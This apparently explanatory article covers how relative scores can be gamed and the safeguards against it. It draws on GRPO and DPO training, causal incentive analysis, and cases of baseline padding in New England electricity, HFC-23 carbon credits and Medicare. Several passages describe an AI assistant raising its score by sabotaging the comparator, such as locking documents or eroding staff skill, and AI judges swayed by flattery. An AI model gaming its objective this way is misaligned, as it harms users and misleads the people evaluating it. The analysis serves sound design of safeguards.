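# Safeguards for relative objectives: frozen baselines, absolute floors, comparators the agent cannot affect, and hidden reference sets

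## What a relative objective is and how it can be gamed

A relative objective is a score that depends on how the result of an agent (a person, firm or AI system) compares with another result, called the comparator. The comparator may be the agent's own past result, a rival's result, the output of a reference model, or an estimate of what would have happened without the agent. Sales contests and class ranks are relative objectives. Developers of language models often use them too, when they reward one answer for beating another or report how often a new model wins against an old one. Any such score can rise without any improvement in the agent's result. The four main safeguards are to fix the comparator in advance, to require the result itself to meet a minimum, to choose a comparator that the agent cannot affect, and to keep the test items hidden and replace them from time to time.

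The simplest relative score is a difference,

S = V − C,

where V is the agent's result, C is the comparator, and higher is better. A comparator that stands for how things were, or would have been, without the agent's effort is a baseline. Between two periods the score changes by ΔS = ΔV − ΔC. It tracks the agent's own improvement exactly while C stays put, and a fall in C counts for as much as an equal rise in V.

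Suppose an employer introduces an AI assistant and scores it on minutes saved per task. At launch, staff take 60 minutes over a typical task without the assistant and 45 with it, so the score is 15. A year later they take 75 minutes without it and 50 with it. The score has risen to 25, although staff using the assistant are slower than they were at launch. Since fewer minutes are better, V is minus the time with the assistant and C is minus the time without it. V fell by 5 and C fell by 15, so the score, V − C, rose by 10.

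### Forms of the score

| Form | Formula | What improves it apart from a better result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | V − C | A lower C, unit for unit |
| Ratio | V / C | A lower C, and more so the further V is ahead |
| Rank | 1 + the number of rivals with a higher result | A rival's fall from above V to below it |
| Win rate | Share of comparisons that the agent's result wins | Weaker opponents, or a judge with exploitable tastes |
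| Regret (lower is better) | V* − V, where V* is the best result available | A lower V* |

When an agent is ahead of its comparator, it can raise the ratio V/C more by lowering C than by raising V by the same amount. If V is 20 and C is 10, the ratio is 2. Raising V by one unit brings it to 2.1, while lowering C by one unit brings it to 2.22. The advantage of lowering C grows as the agent gets further ahead. An agent can also keep its regret small either by coming close to the best available result or by removing the options that made that result possible.

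Rank and win rate discard the size of the lead, but a related score used in training language models keeps the size and rescales it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1, samples several answers to one prompt and gives each the score (r − μ)/σ, where r is the answer's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of rewards in the group. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) shows that the same pair of answers can therefore carry different weight depending on the other answers in the group. Dividing by σ also turns small differences into large ones, so rewards of 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82 yield the same scores as rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

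Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, traced a failure in the training of image generators to this division. Their reward models gave similar images nearly identical scores, and the rescaling magnified the small differences. Over long training, the scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark. They then replaced the scores with win rates, so that an image in a group of G scored the number of other images it beat divided by G − 1. This substantially reduced the problem, so one relative score can correct a fault in another.

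### Why designers compare

The classic economic argument for relative evaluation is that comparing agents filters out the luck they share. Let an agent's result be x = e + ε, where e is effort and ε is everything outside the agent's control, such as the state of the market. An employer who sees only x cannot tell a lazy worker in a good year from a diligent one in a bad year. The result of a colleague who faced the same market supplies the missing information. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, argued that relative evaluation is valuable solely as a way to extract information. His Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives the general rule that an extra signal is worth using if and only if it provides information about what the agent did that the agent's own result does not.

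The noise ε in each worker's result can be split into a part that both workers share, with variance c, and a part private to each, with variance p. One worker's result then has noise variance c + p. The difference between the two results has noise variance 2p, because subtracting removes the shared part but adds the colleague's private noise. Comparing with one colleague therefore reduces the noise only if c is larger than p. Comparing with the average of n colleagues reduces it whenever c is larger than p/n.

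Cancelling out luck may be unwise even when the agent and its comparators mostly share it. Holmström gives the example of oil executives, whose investment decisions should respond to the oil price and will be distorted if the firm removes the effect of that price from their pay entirely.

Subtraction removes whatever affected both results equally, whether chance or the agent caused it. If the employer's tasks were harder in the second year and would have taken anyone longer, 25 minutes is the fair figure and the slower aided time is misleading. But if the tasks were the same and staff had lost practice because the assistant had been doing their work, the 25 minutes include harm that the assistant caused. The score is the same in both cases, and the employer can't tell them apart from the four timings alone.

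Another reason to use comparisons is that people compare more reliably than they rate. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, with 100 people on each. Some participants gave every item a number, while others said only which of two items had the larger number. The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could score both groups the same way. Direct comparison had less error and took less time in all seven tasks. The error was 6% against 18% for the areas of circles, 17% against 46% for distances between cities, and 29% against 31% for advertising taglines. For the taglines, "error" meant disagreement among participants. However, one comparison yields only a single bit of information, so comparing is better overall only when its noise is low enough.

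Experts show the same pattern. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had practising lawyers assess answers to 30 legal tasks. A language model had written the answers at three intended levels of quality. Comparisons scored 0.669 on a per-judgment measure of how well the lawyers recovered the intended order, while rubric scores (points for meeting listed criteria) reached 0.542. The comparisons also took less than half the time. The quality differences were artificial, which limits the result somewhat. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, avoided that problem by measuring agreement instead. Fifteen experts both rated and compared 150 Chinese paintings, and their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. But the comparisons gave only an order in arbitrary units, so Zhao and colleagues needed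 the ratings to say how good a painting was.

Comparisons did worse in a test of AI judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the losing answer in each pair to be more assertive, wordy or flattering, then had four language models judge again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the models compared the answers side by side, and in 9% when they scored each answer alone. The use of AI judges can't be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues found that comparisons did better with AI graders too. A likelier explanation is that nobody in the legal study was trying to win. Comparison helps judges detect small differences that are real, but a contestant can exploit that sensitivity by manufacturing differences.

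The last reason lies in the data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models, often starts from people's choices between two answers. In the usual pairwise methods, as Gaikwad sets them out, the training loss depends only on the margin Δ = s(y⁺) − s(y⁻), the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. Add 100 to every score and all margins stay the same, so the choices fix a reward only up to a constant. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method of this family, builds a comparator into the score itself:

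s(y) = β [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)].

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref is the reference policy from which the method measures how far the model has moved, and β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to π_ref. Data of this kind can establish that one answer is better than another, but not whether either is good enough to use.

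### Four ways to score well without improving

Gaming a relative score is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) tested the law by training agents in small simulated environments on an imperfect stand-in for the true reward. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued. Their stand-ins were imperfect in many arbitrary ways, so this figure does not estimate how often the same thing would happen with relative scores. A relative score is imperfect in a known way, since S differs from V by exactly C, and this makes the ways to game it easier to list.

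An agent can worsen the comparator during scoring. An assistant can slow down unaided staff by saving documents in a format they cannot easily edit without it. A salesman can keep leads from the colleague he is compared with. Holmström warns that comparing people who work together harms their cooperation or leads them to collude, and sabotage is a stronger form of the same problem. The safeguard is an influence-proof comparator, whose value does not depend on anything the agent does. Times from a similar office that never had the assistant might work, provided the assistant's effects do not reach that office.

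The baseline can also be manipulated before scoring starts. A vendor who chooses which week to time unaided staff can pick one with many new recruits, and a manager who wants the project to look good can let people work slowly that week. The measured gain will then be false even if everything afterwards is honest. A frozen baseline, which the designer sets before optimisation begins and does not change, prevents later tampering but does not remove padding already in the number. The date of the freeze and the choice of who does the measuring therefore matter as much as the freeze.

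The gap between the two sides can also grow while both fall, even if nobody deliberately changes the comparator. This happens in the minutes-saved example, and it can happen with pairwise losses too. Suppose that in DPO the preferred answer's score falls from 0 to −1 and the rejected answer's from 0 to −3. The margin Δ grows from 0 to 2 and the loss, log(1 + e^−Δ), falls from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the model now gives the preferred answer a lower probability than the reference policy did. The algebra shows only that the objective allows this outcome, not how often training produces it. An absolute floor guards against this by setting a minimum level of the result itself that the agent must meet, whatever its relative gain. For the assistant, the floor would be a limit on how long aided work may take.

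Finally, an agent can fit the particular items in the test. If the employer always times the same fifty tasks, the vendor can tune the assistant to those fifty, and it may save time only on them. V and C are then both accurate for those fifty tasks, but not for the employer's other tasks. To counter this, designers use a hidden reference set, whose test items or opponents neither the agent nor its developer sees, or a rotating one, whose items they replace on a schedule. Hiding items helps less when the judge is flawed. A judge with the preference for assertive prose that Tripathi and colleagues found would favor an assertive model on new questions as well as old ones.

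### Incentive and influence

It matters for all four safeguards whether an agent gains from changing the comparator or merely happens to change it. An agent has an incentive over a variable if changing the variable would raise the agent's score. It has influence over the variable if its actions change the variable for any reason.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) made the distinction exact with causal influence diagrams. These are graphs in which arrows run from causes to effects, with special nodes for the agent's decision and for its utility, the quantity it maximises. An instrumental control incentive over a variable X requires that X be both possible and useful to control. A diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. If every optimal course of action changes X but X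 does not affect the utility, the agent influences X as a side effect and has no incentive to control it.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and is scored on clicks. Posts affect users' opinions, which in turn affect clicks, so the system has an incentive to shift opinions, perhaps because more emotional users click more predictably. They proposed rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts users would have made with their original opinions. Changing users' opinions then no longer raises the score. *MONA* (2025), a proposal for making agents optimise only one step ahead, still uses the criterion to prove that such agents have no control incentive over later states and rewards. However, applying the criterion requires knowing what causes what, and it doesn't measure how strong an incentive is.

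In the minutes-saved example, the assistant's behaviour affects the skill of the staff, which affects their unaided times and therefore the score. This matters even if the assistant isn't scheming, because a training process that reinforces whatever raised the score will also reinforce behaviour that wears skills down. If the employer stops feeding new unaided times into the score, changes in skill no longer affect it through those times. That removes the incentive to influence skill, but the assistant's behaviour still influences it. An assistant that does people's work for them may leave them out of practice under either scoring rule.

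Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, say that removing the incentive is enough only if the variable is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed the right way in the right places but survives any amount of fumbling. They consider proving stability an open problem. Staff skill seems unlikely to qualify as stable, because disuse alone can damage it. An employer who has dropped unaided times from the score may also have stopped measuring them.

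## Freezing the baseline before optimisation begins

To freeze a baseline, a designer chooses the quantity to compare and measures it over a set period, the baseline window. The designer then seals the value, allowing only adjustments specified in advance, and compares every later result with it. In the minutes-saved example, the employer could time unaided staff for some weeks before the assistant arrives, record 60 minutes, and promise to change that figure only if an outside test shows that the tasks have become harder. A year later, when aided staff take 50 minutes, the score is 60 − 50 = 10, down from 15 at launch, whereas the live comparison showed a rise to 25.

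Sealing the baseline removes the reward for worsening the comparator. If an agent chooses between actions a and b after the seal, its scores differ by

S(a) − S(b) = [V(a) − C] − [V(b) − C] = V(a) − V(b).

If the baseline C is frozen, it cancels when the scores V − C of two actions are compared, so the action with the better result always gets the better score. The ratio V/C gives the same ranking as long as C is positive. Adjusting C preserves this ranking if the adjustment depends only on things the agent cannot affect, such as the weather. If the agent can trigger or block the adjustment, C can differ between actions and change their ranking.

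Direct preference optimisation normally uses a frozen comparator. Developers copy the model before training starts and keep the copy unchanged as the reference policy, so training cannot raise the score by making the reference worse.

Sealing does not remove earlier padding, and an agent that knows the dates of the window can weigh the cost of padding against the later gain. Suppose that holding back costs k for each day of the window, and that the padding brings in g for each day of scoring. With a window of w days and a scoring period of T days, padding pays if

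gT > kw.

Baseline windows are usually short and scoring periods long, so padding the baseline can be worthwhile even when each day of padding loses more than it later gains per day of scoring. A language model in training rarely has this opportunity because its developers make the reference copy before the score exists, but the people who choose and measure the baseline do.

### Paper mills in New England

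From 2005, the grid operator ISO New England paid large electricity users to draw less power from the grid at busy times. A participant offered a reduction for the next working day, between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m., at a price it chose. If the operator accepted, it paid for the difference between the participant's baseline and its metered draw. A mill with a baseline of 19 megawatts (MW) that drew 16 MW was paid for 3 MW. A participant could therefore inflate its baseline, and so its payment, by drawing more power while the operator was measuring the baseline.

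The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates US wholesale electricity markets, set out the baseline rules in its *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a mill in Maine. A new participant's baseline was its average electricity use for each hour of the day over the first five business days after approval. The operator then updated it daily with a weighted average of the old baseline and the latest meter reading, but skipped any day on which it had accepted an offer. Without that exception, a mill that cut its consumption would have lowered its own baseline and its later pay, a form of the ratchet effect. But the exception also let a mill keep its first baseline indefinitely by making an acceptable offer every day.

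Rumford Paper Company, also in Maine, used about 95 MW and normally made nearly all of it with its own generator. In 2007 Richard Silkman, who ran the consultancy Competitive Energy Services (CES), proposed that the mill turn the generator down during the five measured days and buy the missing power from the grid. Rumford's managers repeatedly asked whether this was legitimate, and the consultants assured them that it was. FERC's investigators put the cut in generation at 30 to 40 MW, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013). FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against Silkman gives meter readings showing that Rumford drew 30 to 45 MW from the grid in the measured hours, and 5 to 10 MW once they ended each evening. After the five days, the mill ran its generator as usual, and its normal use of grid power looked like a large reduction.

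To keep the baseline in place, Rumford and its consultants offered reductions on almost every working day from the end of July 2007 to early February 2008. They nearly always asked for the minimum price of $50 per megawatt-hour. Market prices were higher, so the operator nearly always accepted.

According to FERC, Lincoln did the same on a smaller scale. Shortly before 7 a.m. on each day of the window, it cut a generator's output by about 3 MW, and its draw from the grid rose from about 16 MW to about 19 MW. The draw fell back at 6 p.m.

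| | Rumford | Lincoln |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in own generation during the window | 30–40 MW | about 3 MW |
| Cost of replacement power | $120,000 | $10,000 |
| Consumers' payments for reductions that never occurred | $3,336,965 | $445,901 |
| The mill's share | $2,836,419 | $379,016 |
| Mill's receipts per dollar spent on padding | about $24 | about $38 |

Rumford's padding cost the mill about $24,000 for each day of the window, then brought in about $22,000 a day over the roughly 130 working days that followed. Each day of padding cost more than a day of the scoring period returned, so the scheme was profitable only because the scoring period was about 26 times as long as the window.

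Lincoln's baseline also shows how quickly updating can remove padding. The operator did not accept Lincoln's offers on seven days, five of them because Lincoln missed the deadline. By February the baseline had fallen from 19.39 to 17.73 MW, losing more than half the original padding. A new generator that Lincoln began testing in November may explain some of the fall.

Lincoln acknowledged turning down the generator but denied fraud. It argued that nobody had told it how to set a baseline and that no rule defined normal operation. It also said that the generator was unreliable, so a baseline without it was a fair forecast of the mill's future needs. FERC answered that a participant only had to run its plant as usual during the window, and that cutting cheap generation only during the measured hours served no legitimate purpose. FERC staff added that the generator had been out of service only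 three times between July and December 2007. Lincoln's argument still points to a weakness in the design. A baseline is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and if the designer never says which conditions count as normal, participants can choose the ones that favour them.

The cases ended in settlements. In March 2013, Rumford agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return the $2.84 million it had received. Because Rumford was in bankruptcy, FERC accepted $3.04 million in total, about $200,000 more than the mill had received. Rumford admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied that they amounted to fraud.

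Lincoln continued to contest the case, and in August 2013 FERC ordered it to pay a $5 million penalty and return $379,016. When Lincoln did not pay, FERC sued in federal court. Lincoln filed for bankruptcy in 2015. A judge refused to dismiss the case in April 2016, and the two sides settled that June, as FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) records. Lincoln too accepted the facts without admitting or denying fraud. FERC obtained claims for the full sums against the bankrupt company, but did not know how much it would collect.

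FERC had assessed penalties of $1.25 million against Silkman and, according to its *Show Cause Orders*, $7.5 million against CES. Both contested the penalties for years. Mediation began in February 2020, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Hidden Insights in the FERC 2020 Report of Enforcement* (2020), and they settled that November. Silkman accepted a $600,000 penalty, and CES accepted a $708,159 penalty and agreed to return $166,841, according to FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2020*. The total of $1,475,000 was about a sixth of what FERC had first demanded, and they had seven years to pay it, according to Portland Press Herald's *Long-running dispute over regional energy market settled* (2020).

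ISO New England had acted much sooner, raising the minimum offer from $50 to $121 in February 2008 so that it would accept fewer offers and update baselines more often. This targeted the method of preserving the padding but left the five-day window as it was. The operator told FERC that changing the baseline formula itself could take from several months to more than a year.

### Waste gases and carbon credits

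HFC-23 is a potent greenhouse gas and an unavoidable by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, factories in developing countries could capture and burn HFC-23 and sell the resulting carbon credits to polluters in richer countries. Each credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide, and destroying one tonne of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits. These projects received a third of all CDM credits, according to *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016).

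Because the credits were worth far more than the cost of burning the gas, a factory could profit by making extra waste and destroying it. The CDM's regulators tried to prevent this with historical limits. Under the first two versions of their rules, the limit on credited waste rose and fell with the amount of refrigerant a plant made that year, so the plant could raise it by making more. Versions 3 to 5, which covered most of the projects, froze it instead:

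annual limit = highest yearly HCFC-22 output in the window × waste ratio.

The waste ratio, in tonnes of HFC-23 per tonne of HCFC-22, was either 3% or the plant's lowest ratio in a window ending in 2004, whichever was less. Munnings and colleagues give the start of the window as 2001 in one place and 2002 in another. A plant had to have operated for at least three years of the window, which excluded new factories, and its limit stayed fixed for a crediting period of seven or ten years.

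A plant that made 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant in its best year and had a lowest ratio of 2.8% could earn credits on 280 tonnes of HFC-23 a year, or about 3.3 million credits. Making another 1,000 tonnes of refrigerant in that best year would have raised the limit by 28 tonnes, or about 330,000 credits a year.

Plants had time to do this, because the programme became public in 2003 and the window ran through 2004. One year of high production was enough to raise the output figure. The ratio was harder to inflate, since the formula used the lowest year and part of the window came before the announcement. A plant could avoid improving its ratio, but it could not undo a low figure already on record. Munnings and colleagues cite 2008 work by Michael Wara as evidence that plants did increase their HFC-23 during the window by changing either output or the ratio.

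Munnings and colleagues report, from plant data Lambert Schneider published in 2011, that after the freeze one Chinese plant sharply reduced or even stopped its HCFC-22 production when it could earn no more credits for the period. They found similar behaviour at a plant in Mexico. The limit therefore worked at the margin, since the plants stopped making waste that earned nothing. But a factory that stops work when the credits run out was probably producing some of its refrigerant to earn them. Munnings and colleagues think such plants would still have emitted HFC-23 without the CDM, but less of it, in which case the frozen limit was too generous.

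Russian plants earned credits under a separate Kyoto scheme, Joint Implementation, using methods that Munnings and colleagues describe as significantly different from the CDM's. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reported a study of two of these plants by Schneider and Anja Kollmuss. Waste HFC-23 and SF6, another potent greenhouse gas, rose sharply between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013, with no matching rise in useful products. At the HaloPolymer plant in Perm, which made SF6 for electrical equipment, waste SF6 rose from 2% of useful output before the plant could earn credits to 16.9% from 2008 to 2010.

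Schneider estimated that the Russian plants received 28 to 33 million credits they could not have earned under a binding limit based on their earlier waste ratios. The production figures alone do not show whether the Russian rules lacked such a limit from the start or whether someone loosened it later. Either way, the baseline moved with the plants' waste while they were earning credits. Freezing is meant to prevent this, so the Russian cases are stronger evidence against leaving a baseline open than against freezing one.

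Munnings and colleagues asked whether padding had made the CDM harmful overall. They studied 12 projects, 11 of them in China, from 2006 to 2013. They counted both credits that matched no real reduction and reductions that earned no credit. To do this, they compared the frozen limits with three estimates of what the plants would have emitted without the CDM. They repeated the calculation for a hypothetical CDM without padding. The table gives their results in tonnes of HFC-23. A positive net effect means that the credits allowed more emissions than the projects prevented.

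| Emissions without the scheme | Credits without reductions | Reductions without credits | Net effect | Net effect with no padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11,484 | 3,507 | +7,977 | +4,483 |
| Intermediate | 5,926 | 5,941 | −15 | −5,129 |
| High | 187 | 34,187 | −34,000 | −37,495 |

Munnings and colleagues consider it likely that over-crediting and under-crediting nearly cancelled out, as in the intermediate row. They attribute the under-crediting to using each plant's lowest waste ratio and to keeping limits constant while the industry was expected to grow. The constant limits were a baseline that became outdated, but the error happened to be on the safe side because it led to too few credits.

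The balance depends heavily on which estimate is right. The low estimate assumes that plants would have adopted the burning equipment anyway, yet the authors knew of no plant in a developing country that had done so outside the CDM. The high estimate applies growth across the whole industry, including new factories, to existing plants. The intermediate estimate avoids both problems, but it rests on one expert's judgement of how fast a single plant might grow.

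The last two columns show that padding worsened the net effect in every row, by about 3,500 to 5,100 tonnes of HFC-23, even where the total remained favourable. This may be an overestimate, because some of what the calculation treats as padding may have been ordinary growth. The no-padding case assumes that output across all developing countries grew after 2002 at a forecast rate of about 26,000 tonnes a year, but production in China alone later grew by about 40,000 to 50,000 tonnes a year.

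By then, the European Union and New Zealand had barred companies from using HFC-23 credits in their carbon markets. Munnings and colleagues argue that a ban is probably unfounded if it rests only on the claim that these projects cut emissions by far less than they were credited for.

### Protecting the window

According to Munnings and colleagues, the simplest remedy is to avoid announcing a scheme while participants can still change their behaviour during the baseline window. Using a window that lies wholly in the past achieves this without secrecy. If the CDM's window had closed at the end of 2002, before the programme became public, plants could not have inflated their baselines in response. Some AI safety thresholds likewise refer to a past year.

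A baseline drawn from a past period requires existing records, and ISO New England counted its five days only from when it began recording hourly data. Participants who learn that regulators look back may also start padding their figures every year in case that year becomes a baseline.

Using a past window also doesn't prevent selection. A fixed C doesn't affect a firm's best action, but it does affect whether the firm joins. A plant that happened to have an unusually wasteful year in the window gets a generous baseline, so it has more reason to take part. Economists call this adverse selection. It had little effect among the HFC-23 plants because every eligible one joined, but it would be a greater risk in a voluntary scheme where only some firms expect to profit.

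If no records exist, the designer can keep the measured days secret until afterwards. Suppose ISO New England had told Rumford that it would pick five days at random from the next six months. To be sure of the same baseline, Rumford would have had to turn its generator down every working day, or about 126 times. At $24,000 a day, this would have cost about $3 million, more than the $2.84 million it later received. Padding only some of the days would have reduced the cost and the expected gain in the same proportion, so it would have lost money too. A much longer announced window would have a similar effect, but the designer would have to lengthen it whenever the scoring period grew.

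Outside measurement protects a baseline less than it seems to. ISO New England already used accurate meter readings, but they misled it because the mills behaved differently while it was measuring. An outsider is more useful when he can choose when to measure and can look beyond the measurement window. Rumford's mill ran around the clock at a nearly constant load, so comparing the measured hours with the evenings would have shown a jump of at least 20 MW with no change in production.

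The outsider should also not benefit from a generous baseline. When the certification company Bureau Veritas issued its *Determination of the SF6 destruction at JSC "HaloPolymer Perm"* (2011), its client was the plant. International supervisors could review Joint Implementation projects, but host countries decided whether to involve them. According to Schneider, only 3% of credits came from projects with such oversight.

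Host countries had to cancel one of their emission allowances for every credit they issued, which in theory gave them their own reason to be strict. But several had targets well above what they would have emitted anyway, so they could give up surplus allowances without cutting emissions, as Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) explain in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* Kollmuss and her colleagues judged that about three-quarters of all Joint Implementation credits were unlikely to represent additional reductions.

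AI developers face a similar conflict when they compare a new model with an old one themselves. They can give the old model poorer instructions or less computing time, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. An evaluator who chooses the settings for both models prevents this, provided the developer does not also choose the evaluator.

A designer can also take the baseline from a source other than the participant. The CDM's 3% ceiling on the waste ratio did this in part, because a plant with a ratio above 3% gained nothing by raising it further. Version 6 of the rules lowered the ceiling to 1%. The lowest ratio that Munnings and colleagues report for any plant is 1.37%, at a large and advanced factory, so the new ceiling would in practice give every plant the same ratio whatever it did in the window. A plant could still pad its output, because the formula still based the output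 figure on the plant's own history.

A common benchmark fits some participants badly. Under the 1% ceiling, a plant with an actual ratio of 3% could earn credits on only about a third of the waste it destroyed. HFC-23 plants could probably accept such terms because burning the gas cost so little compared with the value of the credits. Munnings and colleagues warn that projects with higher costs might not take part if they had to make large reductions without credit. A participant already better than the benchmark, meanwhile, would earn credits for doing nothing new.

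## Updating a baseline that has gone out of date

A frozen baseline ages as conditions change. Let U be the result that would have occurred without the agent's effort, and e the gain from that effort, so that the agent's result is V = U + e. If the designer freezes the baseline at U₀, the starting value of U, the score at a later time t is

S = Vₜ − U₀ = eₜ + (Uₜ − U₀).

The difference Uₜ − U₀ is drift, which counts in the agent's score even though the agent did not cause it. Suppose that new office software cuts the time for an unaided task from 60 minutes to 52. An employer who keeps the old baseline of 60 then credits the AI assistant with the 8 minutes that the software saved. If tasks instead become much harder, a useful assistant may score below zero.

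Like padding, drift does not change the agent's best action, but it changes how much the designer pays and therefore who takes part. If the reward depends on crossing a threshold, drift can also reduce effort, because an agent that drift has moved far above or below the threshold gains nothing by improving.

A designer can correct drift by multiplying the old baseline by an index of outside conditions, such as local prices. This preserves the agent's incentive as long as the agent cannot affect the index, but it misses any change the index does not cover. Re-basing, which replaces the old baseline with a newer one, accounts for those changes. But the new baseline usually comes from the agent's own recent results, so doing well now makes it harder to score well later.

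### How re-basing weakens the incentive

An agent that foresees this may hold back, which is the ratchet effect. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed it formally in 1980. Suppose that an employer pays a bonus b(y − B), where y is this period's result and B the baseline, and that the next baseline moves a share k of the way towards this period's result:

B_next = B + k(y − B).

One more unit of y earns b now and raises the next baseline by k, which costs the agent bk in the next period. If d is the discount factor, meaning the value today of one unit of reward next period, the net reward for the extra unit is

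b − dbk = b(1 − dk).

With k = 1 and d = 0.9, a tenth of the incentive remains. A worker whose bonus is nominally $100 per unit gains only $10 by producing one more.

This formula counts only the next period. Unless k = 1, part of the increase carries over into later baselines too, shrinking by a factor of 1 − k each time. Adding up all the later losses leaves an incentive of

b(1 − d) / (1 − d + dk).

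| Share k by which the baseline moves | Incentive left, counting the next period only | Incentive left, counting all later periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 53% |
| 0.25 | 78% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

These figures use d = 0.9. If the agent expects to stay, gradual updating therefore protects the incentive much less than the short formula suggests. An agent that cares little about the future or expects to leave soon has less reason to hold back.

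### Medicare's shared savings

Medicare, the US public health insurer mainly for older people, normally pays doctors and hospitals for each service, which rewards them for providing more. Since 2012 the Medicare Shared Savings Program has offered groups of providers a bonus for spending less. Medicare compares a group's spending per patient with a benchmark, and if spending is below the benchmark by more than a minimum percentage, the group receives a share of the savings. Under the simpler contract this share is half, multiplied by a score for quality of care. More than 500 groups take part.

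*Participation and Spending in the Medicare Shared Savings Program* (Cappello, 2025) describes how Medicare first sets the benchmark from a group's spending in the three years before it joins, weighting the latest year at 60%, the middle year at 30% and the earliest at 10%. Medicare then adjusts the benchmark each year for changes in patients' health and local costs. When a three-year agreement period ends, Medicare resets the benchmark to the group's average spending over those three years.

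A dollar saved in the last year of a period therefore lowers each of the next three annual benchmarks by a third of a dollar. With d = 0.9, these reductions are worth 81 cents today, so 19% of the incentive remains. For a dollar saved in the first year, 34% remains because the reductions come later. This assumes that the group stays in the programme, always saves enough to earn a bonus, and has a benchmark based only on its own spending.

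Cappello used a rule change to test whether groups respond to re-basing. Agreement periods that began in 2019 or later last five years, and only the last three count towards the next benchmark. He compared each group's savings rate in counted and uncounted years, controlling for the calendar year and the group's time in the programme. The rate was 0.94 percentage points higher in uncounted years, a difference of about 40% of the average rate of 2.3%. Groups that joined after the change could have timed their entry to suit it, but the estimate was a similar 0.91 points among groups that had joined before it.

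The 40% figure depends on comparing each group with itself. When Cappello also compared across groups, the difference fell to 0.34 points and was only weakly significant. He attributes this to permanent differences between groups, which is plausible, since some regions and hospitals are cheaper than others. The uncounted years also fell mostly during the COVID-19 pandemic, and his method removes shocks that hit every group equally but not those that hit some groups harder.

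Between 2016 and 2018, groups could also extend a three-year period by a year, which kept its first year out of the next benchmark. Savings rates were 1.8 points higher in those first years. This is weaker evidence of holding back, because groups applied for the extension when they renewed, after the first year was over. Groups that had saved a lot in that year had good reason to apply, to keep their low spending out of the benchmark.

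The five-year rule may also have weakened the incentive to save in the years that still count. Each new benchmark now lasts five years, so a dollar saved in a counted year lowers five annual benchmarks by a third of a dollar each. If a group saves that dollar in the final year, those reductions are worth about $1.23 today at d = 0.9, so on the assumptions above the group would lose by saving more that year. Some of the gap that Cappello measured may therefore reflect less saving in counted years instead of more saving in uncounted ones.

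Cappello estimated the total effect with a model in which groups choose each year whether to take part and how hard to try. He then simulated a programme in which a group's spending affected the regional average but not its own benchmark directly. In the simulation, Medicare's spending fell by $104 per person, or about 1%. The model assumes that groups cannot save money by lowering the quality of care.

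Medicare already reduces the ratchet effect by mixing regional spending into the benchmark from a group's second agreement period (from the third for those that joined in 2013):

benchmark = (1 − λ) × own past spending + λ × regional average.

The larger λ is, the less a group's savings lower its later benchmarks, although a large group also moves the regional average. But a group that was already cheaper than its region gets a benchmark above its own past spending, and can earn a bonus without saving anything. A group that was more expensive than its region gets a benchmark below its past spending, and may leave. Cappello found that groups whose benchmark rose because of the regional part had about 70% lower odds of leaving than groups whose benchmark fell. In his simulations, removing the regional part cut Medicare's spending by $48 per person, largely because Medicare paid smaller bonuses.

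Cappello proposes making the regional adjustment depend on results. A low-spending group would get the higher benchmark only if it had saved money against its own benchmark, and a high-spending group that had saved would avoid the reduction. His model predicts a gain of about $4.2 billion, or 0.9% of Medicare's annual costs. No programme has tried the rule, and groups might respond to it in ways the model does not include.

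Medicare has since added another remedy, a prior savings adjustment that can add part of a group's earlier savings back to its new benchmark for agreement periods that begin in 2024 or later. If Medicare adds back a share a, the benchmark moves only 1 − a of the way towards the group's recent spending, so k = 1 − a. In the simple annual model, adding back half would raise the remaining incentive from 10% to 18%. Cappello's data end in 2022, so they don't cover the adjustment.

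### Fixed and moving reference policies

Developers of language models face a version of the ageing problem when they train a model to earn reward while keeping it close to a reference policy, usually a copy of the model from before training. They maximise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E[r(x, y)] is the average reward r for the model's answers y to prompts x. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model π has moved from the reference policy π_ref:

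KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

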